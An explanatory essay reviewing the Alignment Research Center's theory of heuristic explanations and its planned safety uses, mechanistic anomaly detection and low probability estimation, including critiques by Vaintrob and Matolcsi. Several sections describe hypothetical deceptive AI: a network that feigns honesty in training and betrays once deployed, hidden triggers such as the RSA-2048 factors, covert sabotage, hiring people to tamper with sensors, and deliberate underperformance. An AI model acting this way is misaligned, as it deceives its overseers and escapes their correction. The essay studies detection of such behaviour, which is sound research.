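Barring a fluke, no cleverer explanation could get below 23 bits in this case, because the circuit's designer chose the top half at random and then built the bottom half as its opposite. More generally, the Alignment Research Center suggests comparing the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

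Under this measure, a table of memorised facts can count as an explanation of what a network does if no other explanation has a lower total. This is a sensible answer to an old question in interpretability.

The best explanation in this example is also a proof, so the example doesn't show the method's advantage over formal verification. The advantage is clearer for a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for one that researchers had already studied with proofs. His estimates of its accuracy were much closer to the truth than the lower limits they had proved, as expected, because he approximated the error terms where a proof must assume the worst. However, such an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

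ARC had only an outline of a method for large networks. Engineers would start from a general form of explanation with adjustable parameters and tune them by gradient descent to lower the total surprise, probably while the network itself was still in training. They would then use the finished explanation to check the network for dangerous behaviour.

Hilton calls surprise accounting an informal framework with many missing details. One of them is how many bits to count for each observation. Noticing the OR gate counts as 1 bit only if OR and AND were the only candidates and equally likely. If all sixteen possible two-input gates had been equally likely, it would have counted as 4 bits. ARC had no principled way to choose the set of candidates. The choice hardly matters in this example, because the gap between 23 and 107 is so wide, but it could matter a great deal for a computer comparing millions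 of explanations with nearly equal scores.

### An estimator that cannot foresee its own errors

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) tried to add another property to the 2022 list. They argued that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected for any it could predict.

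The running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Someone who has computed none of the digits should expect each to average 4.5 and guess 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 should move the guess to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 should move it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the guess reaches the true value, 78.

Before seeing the first proof, what should you expect your guess to be afterwards? It should be 90, your present guess. If you expected to move up, you should move up now. Probability theory has a law that says this about ordinary expectations, the law of iterated expectations, and the paper asks for the same of G. Where Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of it,

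G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

When an estimator has seen only some of the arguments, its estimate of what it would guess after seeing all of them equals its current guess. The paper's name for this is iterated estimation.

A second condition, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's errors also be unrelated to its other guesses. If G tends to guess too low for Y whenever its guess for another quantity X is high, adding a small multiple of the guess for X would improve the guess for Y. Under the condition, when G is given only the arguments it used for Y, it should estimate that there is no such relation between its error on Y and any guess it could make from some or all of those arguments.

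Christiano and colleagues found two faults in these appealing conditions. First, an estimator might satisfy them by a trick. It could check whether the quantity it is given has the form "my own guess given more arguments" and, if so, return its present guess. This obeys the first equation but provides no information. They left open whether the trick would still work for an estimator that is also linear and respects proofs. Second, the conditions are of little practical help to someone who has not yet written the program G and wants to know what it should do with easy inputs, because even the simplest equation that follows from them contains all of G in the quantity to be estimated.

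They therefore tried a version without self-reference. It considers a large collection of similar quantities and requires the estimator's errors to average zero over the collection and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors that anyone could compute. For example, suppose each quantity is 2c₁ + 3c₂, with c₁ and c₂ drawn at random around zero. An estimator that always returns 3c₂ is right on average, but its errors are proportional to c₁, so it fails if c₁ is one of the predictors.

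This version ran into trouble on both problems they tested it on. The first was to estimate the average product of several correlated random quantities that follow a bell curve. They showed that computing an accurate estimate that is linear in the predictors is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems that computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can solve. They did find fast methods for computing approximately accurate estimates under certain assumptions about the predictors. The second problem was to estimate the permanent of a square grid of numbers, which is calculated by choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products for every possible choice. Ordinary regression on three predictors gave an accurate estimator, but it sometimes returned a negative estimate for a grid of positive numbers, whose permanent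 must be positive. A more natural formula with the same three predictors avoided negative estimates but was not accurate.

The paper concludes that this objective version is unlikely to succeed. It leaves open whether any formal condition captures the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. After two years, ARC had a longer list of desired properties but still no estimator that satisfied all of them. The negative permanents resemble a failure from 2022, when the estimator built on cumulants returned negative probabilities. Both methods handled averages and correlations properly but violated a bound that is easy to prove.

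### Vaintrob's objection and Hilton's reply

Hilton's 2024 overview presents ARC's research as a diagram with arrows from heuristic explanations, through several intermediate problems, to aligned AI. Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who had done a work trial of about three months at ARC that spring, replied in the comments. He liked much of the research but thought that too much of the plan depended on heuristic explanations, the box at the root of the diagram.

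Vaintrob wrote that ARC was behaving as if its direction were the foundation of a "universal theory of interpretability". He compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who believes that a theory of all physics can grow out of cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple rules. Wolfram could draw a similar diagram, with cellular automata at the root and all of science above them. Cellular automata are interesting, and a better theory of them might help physicists, but it doesn't follow that physics rests on them. In the same way, Vaintrob thought it useful to study which parts of a network can be treated as independent or as noise, but he saw no evidence that this would yield a general theory of when one interpretation of a network is more correct than another.

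He also thought that surprise accounting does less than it appears to, because it measures how much an interpretation explains only once you have the interpretation and good independence assumptions to go with it, and doesn't help you find either. He wanted ideas about real networks, for example which independence assumption would fit the random texture of a cat's fur in a network that recognises or draws cats. ARC had no proposal for that. He expected explanations of networks to depend on particular facts about learning and the world, which researchers would have to discover case by case.

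Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and said he could not fully rebut it. He responded separately to several claims that Vaintrob had treated together. He was comfortable defending the claim that explanations should be mathematical, and thought it promising that they should also satisfy something like surprise accounting. He considered it a reasonable best guess that they should rest on independence assumptions, but thought ARC should not be too attached to that idea. He thought that requiring an estimator to satisfy specific lists of properties, like those of 2022 and 2024, was probably too narrow, and that in hindsight ARC had spent too much effort on it.

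This is a large concession, because the lists of properties were the most definite part of the theory. Hilton defended without reservation only the claim that explanations should be written in mathematics rather than words. He had a fair case for it. Interpretability researchers had so far done little better than simple baselines on practical tasks. Under worst-case assumptions, explanations in words must fail at some scale, and they may be failing already. Most of the field's effort goes into experiments, which may all depend on the same convenient facts about present networks. Hilton also did not accept that a complicated system can only have a piecemeal explanation. SGD is a simple procedure that builds complicated networks in small steps, so perhaps another simple procedure could build the explanations alongside it.

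He also thought ARC should respond to the criticism by dropping properties that it could not connect to an application. It should look for concrete cases that would either refute its intuitions or convince outsiders, and work on problems, such as estimating rare behaviour, that do not depend on one form of explanation. It should also follow rival theories, though he doubted that close collaboration would be productive. He thought ARC was already doing all of this to some extent.

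Vaintrob replied that beating baselines was the wrong test, because Darwin's theory would have failed it until somebody used it to breed better crops. He also argued that a theory can be robust and still make assumptions. Physicists often rely on assumptions that stay true when the system changes a little and fail visibly when it changes a lot. A theory that made such assumptions about real networks could tolerate some strangeness, and even some deception, and he expected it to be far richer than a theory that assumes nothing. Christiano had said in 2021 that he would accept such assumptions if somebody could state them precisely. Hilton answered that their views were similar, and that ARC was using experiments on toy systems to turn interpretability researchers' stories into semi-formal explanations.

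In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, Vaintrob writes that he had left ARC believing that its hope of joining statistics and logic in one formal system made no sense. A later conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson partly changed his mind. He had missed the no-coincidence principle, roughly the conjecture that when a circuit does something very unlikely, something in its structure explains why. A general account of such explanations would have to include both proofs and statistics, because the reason is sometimes a theorem and sometimes only that the last layer has more ORs than ANDs. He now thought that this was a real and interesting problem.

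He blamed some of his confusion on the twin primes, which he called largely a red herring, at least for mathematicians. Their knowledge of twin primes comes from deep theorems that look nothing like the small logical and statistical steps ARC has in mind for circuits. He still expected cryptography to defeat the most ambitious versions of the plan, since a circuit's behaviour may have a good reason that nobody can find without a secret key. He also still did not think ARC had produced results exciting enough to show that the field would be productive. He advised spending less time on universal questions and more on what one can learn about a particular system under stated assumptions, and he understood that ARC was already moving in that direction.

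## 2022 to 2025: two safety uses planned for explanations

ARC hoped to use explanations of networks to make AI systems safer. According to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, most of its work aims at either eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) or alignment robustness. An AI system's alignment is robust if the system keeps trying to do what its operators want even when its inputs are unlike those in training. Deceptive alignment is the standard example of a robustness failure.

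The two problems overlap because people who could find out what an AI believes could also check whether its actions make sense as attempts to help.

ARC planned to use explanations differently for each problem. For ELK, it proposed mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which would flag an input when the network produces its usual good-looking output for an unusual internal reason. For alignment robustness, it proposed low probability estimation (LPE), which would estimate how often a network does something too rare to show up in random tests. ARC's researchers worked on both plans while still trying to define what an explanation is.

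### The usual reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from late 2022, returns to the example of the diamond in the vault. The trainers first collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera and nobody has tampered with anything. The predictor's forecasts for these situations are extremely regular. Millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, different cameras show it from consistent angles, and it looks the same from frame to frame.

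One explanation for this regularity is that SGD trained the predictor to match reality, and real diamonds stay where they are. That would be true of any good predictor, so it doesn't help distinguish one case from another. ARC wanted an explanation, π, that refers only to the weights and the inputs and shows how this computation produces the regularity. For a predictor that simulates physics, π might be that cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms, while for a simpler predictor it might be that the network represents whole objects, which persist by default.

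The AI then considers a new plan, and the predictor again forecasts a picture of a diamond. A program checks whether π accounts for the picture this time. Suppose a robber takes the diamond between two frames and leaves a fake that reflects light in the same way. The picture hasn't changed, but π no longer explains it, because the atoms did not stay in place. Even a replica perfect to the last atom would fail the check. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave everything as it was. π also fails to explain the picture if the robber interferes with the camera instead, because the picture no longer comes from light reflected by the diamond.

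ARC thought it might be impossible to steal the diamond while it still appeared on camera for the usual reason. If so, the plan avoids the hardest part of training a reporter, which is translating the predictor's concepts into human ones, and π can be a piece of mathematics that no human understands.

Ordinary anomaly detection flags strange inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag an input only if the network processes it abnormally, however strange or ordinary the input looks. ARC suggested a toy test in the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which patterns called gliders travel. The grid has two sensors, and in every training case a single glider passes one sensor and reaches the other 200 steps later. The detector should flag cases in which two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

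ARC also proposed tests on backdoors. An attacker trains a network to work normally except on inputs with a hidden trigger, and a detector has to recognise those inputs when they arrive. The test is hardest when the detector's designers have to commit to a method before the attacker chooses a backdoor. The later experiments on quirky models were similar, but their detectors did not use explanations, so their mixed results do not show whether ARC's plan works.

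### When tampering is already in the training data

No matter how carefully the trainers choose their cases, tampering may have some small probability on the training data. A complete explanation of why the diamond appears on camera would then include tampering, so the check would not flag a new case of tampering.

ARC's answer was to allow for leaving out the rare parts of an explanation. In the simplest version, there are N separate reasons for the diamond to appear on camera, with probabilities p₁, …, p_N. The trainers choose a small number ε that they believe is larger than the total probability of all the bad reasons. A set S of reasons counts as "plausibly good" if it covers nearly everything that happened in training:

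Σ_{k in S} pₖ ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

For a new input, the program looks for the plausibly good set that explains the least of the predictor's forecast. If it finds one that does not explain the diamond's appearance, it raises an alarm.

Suppose, for illustration, that nobody comes near the vault in 90 per cent of the training cases, the lock stops a thief in 9.9 per cent, and somebody tampers with the camera in 0.1 per cent. With ε at 1 per cent, a plausibly good set can leave out tampering, but it can't leave out the lock. A new case that depends on tampering therefore raises the alarm, and one that depends on the lock doesn't. The program flags tampering because it was rare in training, so it needs no information about whether tampering is bad.

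Good reasons can be rare too. In ARC's example, ε is one in a billion, and the diamond stays on camera for a billion different, equally common good reasons, so any one of them is as suspicious as tampering. ARC considered this manageable because trainers could choose a smaller ε or ask the AI for plans that work for a more typical mix of reasons.

### The clever defence

ARC was more concerned about good reasons that never occurred in training. Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault during training, but in use a robber arrives and the AI stops him with an ingenious defence. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason, so the program may raise the same alarm as it would for a faked picture. That is a serious fault, because ELK was supposed to let people use plans they couldn't have thought of themselves. It matters less for deceptive alignment, where people could look more closely at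 every flagged case.

ARC sketched a solution using a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. When the defence works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there, but they can also agree because a robber has faked both. ARC proposed to look for an explanation that covers nearly all the agreement between the sensors in training. In the new case, the same explanation should cover each reading separately, but as little as possible of their agreement.

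After a successful defence, such an explanation can account for the readings only by including that the diamond is safe, which also accounts for their agreement. After tampering, it can include how the robber faked each reading but leave out why the two fakes match. The agreement is then unexplained, so the program raises the alarm. ARC put the idea aside because whether it would work depended on details of the explanations that nobody knew yet.

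### False alarms and hired tamperers

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of the plan. With ARC's support, he then wrote up his objections in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), which ARC recommends to its readers. He estimates the chance that the full plan works at about zero, and writes that his former colleagues usually put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

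His second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), discusses the problem of the clever defence. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots for the diamond, the AI shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi could not see how to define "the usual reason" so that it includes this battle but excludes a tampered camera. His colleagues agreed that a detector based only on training examples would flag the nanobots, but they expected false alarms only in such outlandish cases, while he expected them whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar type of drill. He added that they had hardly anything definite to disagree about, since nobody had an algorithm or much idea of what one would look like.

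By then ARC had another proposal, which Matolcsi thought had grown out of the two sensors. It relies on half-finished tampering looking incoherent. If you delete half of an honest AI's actions, the robber may get the diamond, but then all the cameras will show an empty pedestal. If you delete half of a tampering AI's, one camera may show the diamond while another doesn't. A program could run the predictor on various parts of a plan and reject the plan if the predicted camera images ever conflicted.

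Matolcsi liked the idea but thought it had little to do with explanations. It also fails in several cases. An AI can hire people to do the tampering, and half of a hiring plan doesn't obviously lead to an inconsistent picture. ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. But an honest plan also depends on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and Matolcsi didn't know what the cameras would show if that fact were deleted. An honest AI can also fail the test. If the robber attacks the cameras and the AI defends them, deleting half of the AI's actions leaves half of the cameras unprotected and the pictures inconsistent. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

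ARC's theorists often avoided the question of what counts as anomalous by studying an easier problem called safe distillation, in which a fast AI is trained to give the same answers as a slow AI that everybody trusts. An anomaly is any case where the fast AI's answer differs from the slow AI's, and the detector has to find these cases in about the time the fast AI takes to run. Matolcsi agreed that this problem is well defined but thought it was still hopeless in the worst case. For example, the slow AI might play chess by working through every possible continuation, while the fast one might be a neural network that usually picks the same move. He could not imagine matching the network's activations to steps in the exhaustive search, which a detector would presumably have to do to identify when the network was losing on purpose.

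### A traitor's usual reason

ARC hoped that MAD would also catch deceptive alignment. Suppose a network trained to predict videos wants as many paperclips as possible. In training it predicts honestly, because it has concluded that it will not survive otherwise. Once deployed, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. ARC expected the network's predictions to vary with its beliefs about the videos during training, when its decision to be honest stays the same, but with its strategy during the rebellion. A detector that flagged this change could give people time to shut the network down and retrain it. ARC granted that in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could be a disaster.

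Matolcsi objected that the network always acts for the same reason, which is to gain the most power in the long run. At first that means behaving well, and later it means betrayal. A broad definition of its usual reason would therefore cover the betrayal, and a narrow one would bring back the false alarms. The network might also have committed small acts of sabotage in training that nobody noticed, in which case the betrayal would not be new behavior.

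ARC's rule about leaving out rare reasons helps if the bad mechanism rarely operates in training, but not if the mechanism is a scheming motive behind every good answer. Any explanation that covers 99 per cent of the cases would then have to include the motive. ARC would have to separate the motive from the decision that follows from it, and describe the decision as what changed. There may be a principled way to do that, but nobody had stated it.

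### Why sampling fails on rare events

MAD judges one input at a time, whereas LPE is about a whole range of inputs. Let M be a network, x an input drawn at random from some distribution, and C a program that outputs 1 if the network's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The quantity to estimate is

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]

The obvious way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to run the network on n random inputs and count the catastrophes. If the probability is far below 1/n, the count is almost always zero, whether the true figure is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

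The difference matters if an AI makes enough decisions, as in Christiano's example of one in a quadrillion. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that the inputs may change so that something very rare in training becomes common, especially if an attacker chooses the inputs. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a network that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample of present-day inputs would reveal this. ARC would instead describe a distribution wide enough to give every possible future input at least a tiny probability, and estimate the chance of catastrophe under that distribution.

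Searching for a bad input is better than waiting for one, but the search can be infeasible. For example, if a network computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces one particular output. But it is easy to estimate that output's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the function as random. ARC similarly hoped to explain how a network *could* cause a catastrophe without finding an input on which it does. Trainers could then prefer networks for which no such explanation exists, or use gradient descent to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe.

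### Four estimators on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways of making such estimates. It was ARC's first experimental paper and appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2025. The experiments used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. The models had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They always output the highest-scoring token, so the only randomness was in the input.

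The "catastrophe" was the model producing a particular next token. Wu and Hilton generated eight kinds of input, such as strings of hexadecimal digits, jumbled English words and scraps of Python, drawing each token independently. For every model and kind of input, they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They knew the true probabilities because they had run each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion. The estimators could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find the target token in most cases.

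Two of the four estimators use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution q, which favours inputs likely to produce the target, and correct for this by giving each success the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. For example, suppose the target appears whenever the input contains a certain word, which happens once in 1,000 inputs. If q includes the word half the time, half of the samples succeed and each success counts for 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, which is correct and takes far fewer samples than sampling from p.

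The simpler of the two importance samplers treats each position in the input separately and favours tokens that tend to raise the target's score. The other samples whole inputs by changing one token at a time, and can find tokens that matter only in combination. It is a modified version of an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a chatbot break its rules.

The other two estimators extrapolate from activations, so they work even if the target never appears in the samples. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) is the one based on ARC's ideas. It records the activations just before the output on n random inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes the parts are independent, so any first part can be combined with any second part. This turns n real records into n² hypothetical ones, or more than four billion from 65,000 runs. The estimate is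 the share of these that would produce the target. The last estimator, a simple baseline, assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score follows a bell curve.

Both importance samplers beat QLD, and QLD beat the bell curve, which was barely better than the best constant answer. The simpler importance sampler did better on the smaller models and the other on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton believed this was because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

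### What the searchers' victory means

In his third post, *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi calls this a good paper with a negative result for ARC's methods. When a reader asked about it, he added that these were only the first experiments and the evidence was not conclusive.

The comparison was poorly suited to showing the supposed advantage of explanations. Wu and Hilton needed to know the true probabilities, so they chose events that occur at least once in about a billion random inputs. This excluded events that no search can find, such as a particular output of SHA-256. QLD is also a very slight explanation. It applies only just before the network's output, and everything in it except the independence assumption comes from samples. But the experiment also gave no evidence for ARC's approach. Searching for bad inputs worked better on the events that could be checked.

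Wu and Hilton remained interested in QLD because lowering an estimate like QLD's would be a new way to make a model safer, and it might work where nobody can find a bad input. Using an importance sampler to make a model safer means finding bad inputs and training on them, which is the existing method of adversarial training.

The ranking also depends on the scoring. If t is the true probability and e the estimate, Wu and Hilton's loss is

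t/e − ln(t/e) − 1

An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of about 1.4, and one ten times too low gets about 6.7. The penalty for an estimate of zero would be infinite, and several of the methods often gave zero. So before scoring, Wu and Hilton passed each method's estimates through a formula, ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c to fit the true probabilities of other tokens.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison without the fit, using a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The importance samplers often gave zero for the rarest tokens. QLD never did, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Some of the importance samplers' advantage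 in 2024 may therefore have come from the fit.

They also added their own estimator, which works on activations. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. If a tenth of the activations pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on through nine thresholds, the event has a probability of 10⁻⁹. At each step, the estimator discards the activations that fall short and makes varied copies of the rest. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD beat it because QLD's errors were mostly overestimates.

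An auditor who fears missing a catastrophe might therefore reasonably prefer QLD, although a tendency to overestimate doesn't make a method a good explanation. Parulekar and Liu's method isn't a good explanation either. It samples from a distribution fitted to observed activations, and it made some large underestimates where the fit was poor. Their results suggest that estimators can gain more from using a network's internals than the first experiment implied. But they tested the same three small models, and only on single-token outputs, where anyone worried about a particular token could block it with a filter.

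### Secret signals and unknown correlations

Matolcsi's main worry about LPE was that the real task looks impossible. His example was estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story can reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and he did not see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can search the web while it writes, the answer also depends on what is on the web.

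Even a perfect explanation of the network might not be enough to estimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose the explanation shows that the network misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each of these three properties occurs in two prompts out of 10,000. If they are independent, the probability of all three occurring together is (2/10,000)³, or eight in a trillion. But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others, and that correlation is a fact about people that the network's weights may not reflect.

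According to Matolcsi, ARC replied that an estimate needs to be only as good as the network's own knowledge. If the network knows of the correlation, the explanation should include it, and if not, the network cannot exploit it. Matolcsi found this reasonable as a defence against a scheming AI, but it abandons the goal of predicting ordinary misbehaviour, since a network generally doesn't know how often something will trigger that behaviour. After more than a year at ARC, he still could not say what "knows" meant here. If it refers to the probability a scheming AI assigns to getting a chance to strike, extracting that probability is the same problem as ELK.

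Trainers could also try to lower the estimated probabilities without relying on their exact values. An attacker would look for distributions of inputs on which the estimated chance of catastrophe is high, and SGD would change the network to lower it. Matolcsi thought simple versions were worth trying. But the attacker would have to describe realistic inputs without being able to identify a specific one that causes trouble, and SGD might produce a network that fools the estimator.

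A deceptive network could also choose a signal that no distribution would plausibly contain. In Christiano's example, the network behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a huge published number that nobody has factorised. It can recognise the factors by multiplying them, but until someone finds them, any distribution that people can write down gives them an astronomically small probability. The estimated risk would be just as small, so training would hardly affect the network's plan. ARC accepted that it would need a more sophisticated version of LPE or have to rely on MAD, which examines inputs as they arrive. Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

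An ARC researcher replied in the comments that the posts described the plan and the usual objections well. In their view, the best case for the work rested on an intermediate goal rather than on LPE or MAD. The goal was a formal theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks, which they thought would probably be useful for something. This may be right, but it doesn't answer Matolcsi's objections to the two uses.

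### Anomaly detection on the back burner

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of ARC expects that a working version of MAD would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a system earns high rewards without doing what its trainers wanted. But he writes that nobody has turned this hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He can't explain how MAD would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but the idea is "mostly on the back burner" while they study why networks get a low loss.

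At least one researcher outside ARC has tried to supply what is missing. An undated personal page, *MAD Agenda*, promises concrete mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would be progress towards MAD, though these may not be the single clear statement of the whole problem that Winer has in mind.

MAD is now an optional part of ARC's plan, but LPE is still central. Winer describes the aim as estimating how often a network will cause a catastrophe, then training the network until that estimate is acceptably small.

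## 2024 to 2026: whether explanations exist and can be found

Anomaly detection and low probability estimation both begin with a finished explanation of the network. ARC therefore has to hope that such an explanation exists, and that a computer can find it with about as much compute as it took to train the network. An explanation could exist and still take too long to find, just as a safe's combination is short but may take years to guess.

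### Outrageous coincidences

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) belief that explanations exist comes from mathematics. Fields medallist Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians are so sure of some things they can't prove, such as that every digit is equally common in the decimals of π. According to ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), he answered with a no-coincidence principle, which says that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, someone should be able to point to something that makes the surplus unsurprising.

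The reason need not be a proof. For instance, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are in a certain sense more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians have a good informal explanation, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody has proved.

ARC applies the same idea to networks. A trained network has a far lower loss than a network with random weights. The difference is very unlikely to be luck, so something about the structure of the weights must explain it. Neyman, who wrote ARC's post, found that only some researchers shared this intuition, and that it was hard to argue about because it was so informal. The post therefore gives a formal version, which ARC had worked out in 2023.

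### The conjecture about reversible circuits

In a reversible circuit, no two inputs give the same output. For a reversible circuit C that maps 3n bits to 3n bits, the property P(C) holds if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that takes C and a string of advice π. V runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. It also meets two conditions:

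- For every C that has the property P, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

The property P plays the part of the outrageous coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs were random, each would end in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the chance that none of them did would be about

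(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 20, you would expect about a million hits, and the chance of none is one in a number with some 455,000 digits. ARC suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n gates, wired at random, with each gate permuting the eight possible values of three bits. The number of different circuits this allows for n = 20 has fewer than 70,000 digits, so you wouldn't expect even one to have the property by chance. Yet some do. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns final zeros into final ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some reason of this kind, which can be written down briefly enough for V to check.

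The 99 per cent figure matters because if V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. One input that breaks the property is enough to show that a circuit lacks it, but nobody knows of an equally short certificate that a circuit has it. NP = coNP would mean that such certificates always exist. Most complexity theorists and ARC think this is false.

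V is currently allowed to make mistakes, as long as they affect few random circuits. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n so thoroughly that they look random. Only 2ⁿ essentially different inputs end in n zeros, so the circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V must accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, and it can't distinguish them from the rest, so it accepts them all. These mistakes are allowed because a random circuit almost never leaves a third of its bits unchanged.

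ARC reached this version after easier ones failed. It first considered circuits with a single output bit and the property of always giving 1. Many natural kinds of random circuit give the same output on every input, so that property isn't surprising. A verifier also wouldn't need advice, because it could run the circuit on a few random inputs. In the final version, sampling doesn't work, because a single exception among 2²ⁿ inputs makes the property false.

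### What a proof or a refutation would show

A verifier of this kind would check heuristic arguments as a proof checker checks proofs, so finding one would be a step towards the estimator that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had wanted since 2022. But V might satisfy the conditions through some trick, with advice that doesn't describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason like this than to be false for an unsatisfying reason. A proof of the conjecture also wouldn't show how to find the advice.

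ARC expects that, if the conjecture is true, it can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody can rule out that some enormous circuit has the property by chance. The best result would then be a particular verifier that people have good reason to trust.

If the conjecture is false for a reason related to explanations, ARC says it may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and look for another research direction. A reader pointed out that nobody could refute the conjecture by presenting a family of circuits and proving that they all have the property, because that proof could serve as the advice. Neyman thought this was right for constructive refutations, but someone might still show that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying the circuit.

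There is little evidence so far. ARC tried small circuits that have the property, and according to Neyman, the reason they have it was immediately clear. It is unknown whether this holds for larger circuits, and ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

Some readers rejected the principle. One argued that most truths about simple programs are true for no reason, for example that an arbitrary program stops after exactly 100 steps. Hilton replied that ARC doesn't expect a reason for everything. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility with a 1 per cent chance of being true, there are about a thousand such possibilities, and about ten of them should be true by luck. The principle requires a reason only when coincidences happen much more often than this. That is why ARC chose a property so unlikely that no circuit should have it by chance.

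Matolcsi finds the informal principle dubious but at least somewhat plausible. His most awkward example for the principle is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but nobody at ARC could find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

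Others have since worked on the circuit conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. There must be a limit to how far V's error rate can fall without much more running time. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so if the error rate could fall exponentially with little extra running time, V would soon make no errors at all, and the conjecture would be as strong as NP = coNP.

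### A version for neural networks

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for a kind of random neural network to use instead. They needed networks that behave like random functions before any training, so that outputs on different inputs are nearly independent.

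Whether a network does this depends on its activation function σ, the curve that each neuron applies to its total input. Suppose two inputs are unrelated, with a correlation of 0. After one more layer of a very wide network with suitably scaled random weights, their correlation is

(average of σ)² / (average of σ²)

where both averages are over a standard bell curve. If σ averages zero, the correlation stays at 0, and Dunbar and Aaronson prove that other starting correlations shrink towards 0 exponentially fast with depth, unless one input is a multiple of the other. If the average isn't zero, the correlation settles at some positive value. The popular function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by 0, takes unrelated inputs to a correlation of 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two, and eventually makes all outputs alike. The S-shaped function tanh averages zero, and so does ReLU if you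 subtract about 0.4 from it.

They then restate the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, layers of n neurons and a depth proportional to log n. The surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of +1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. The verifier and the 99 per cent figure are the same as before.

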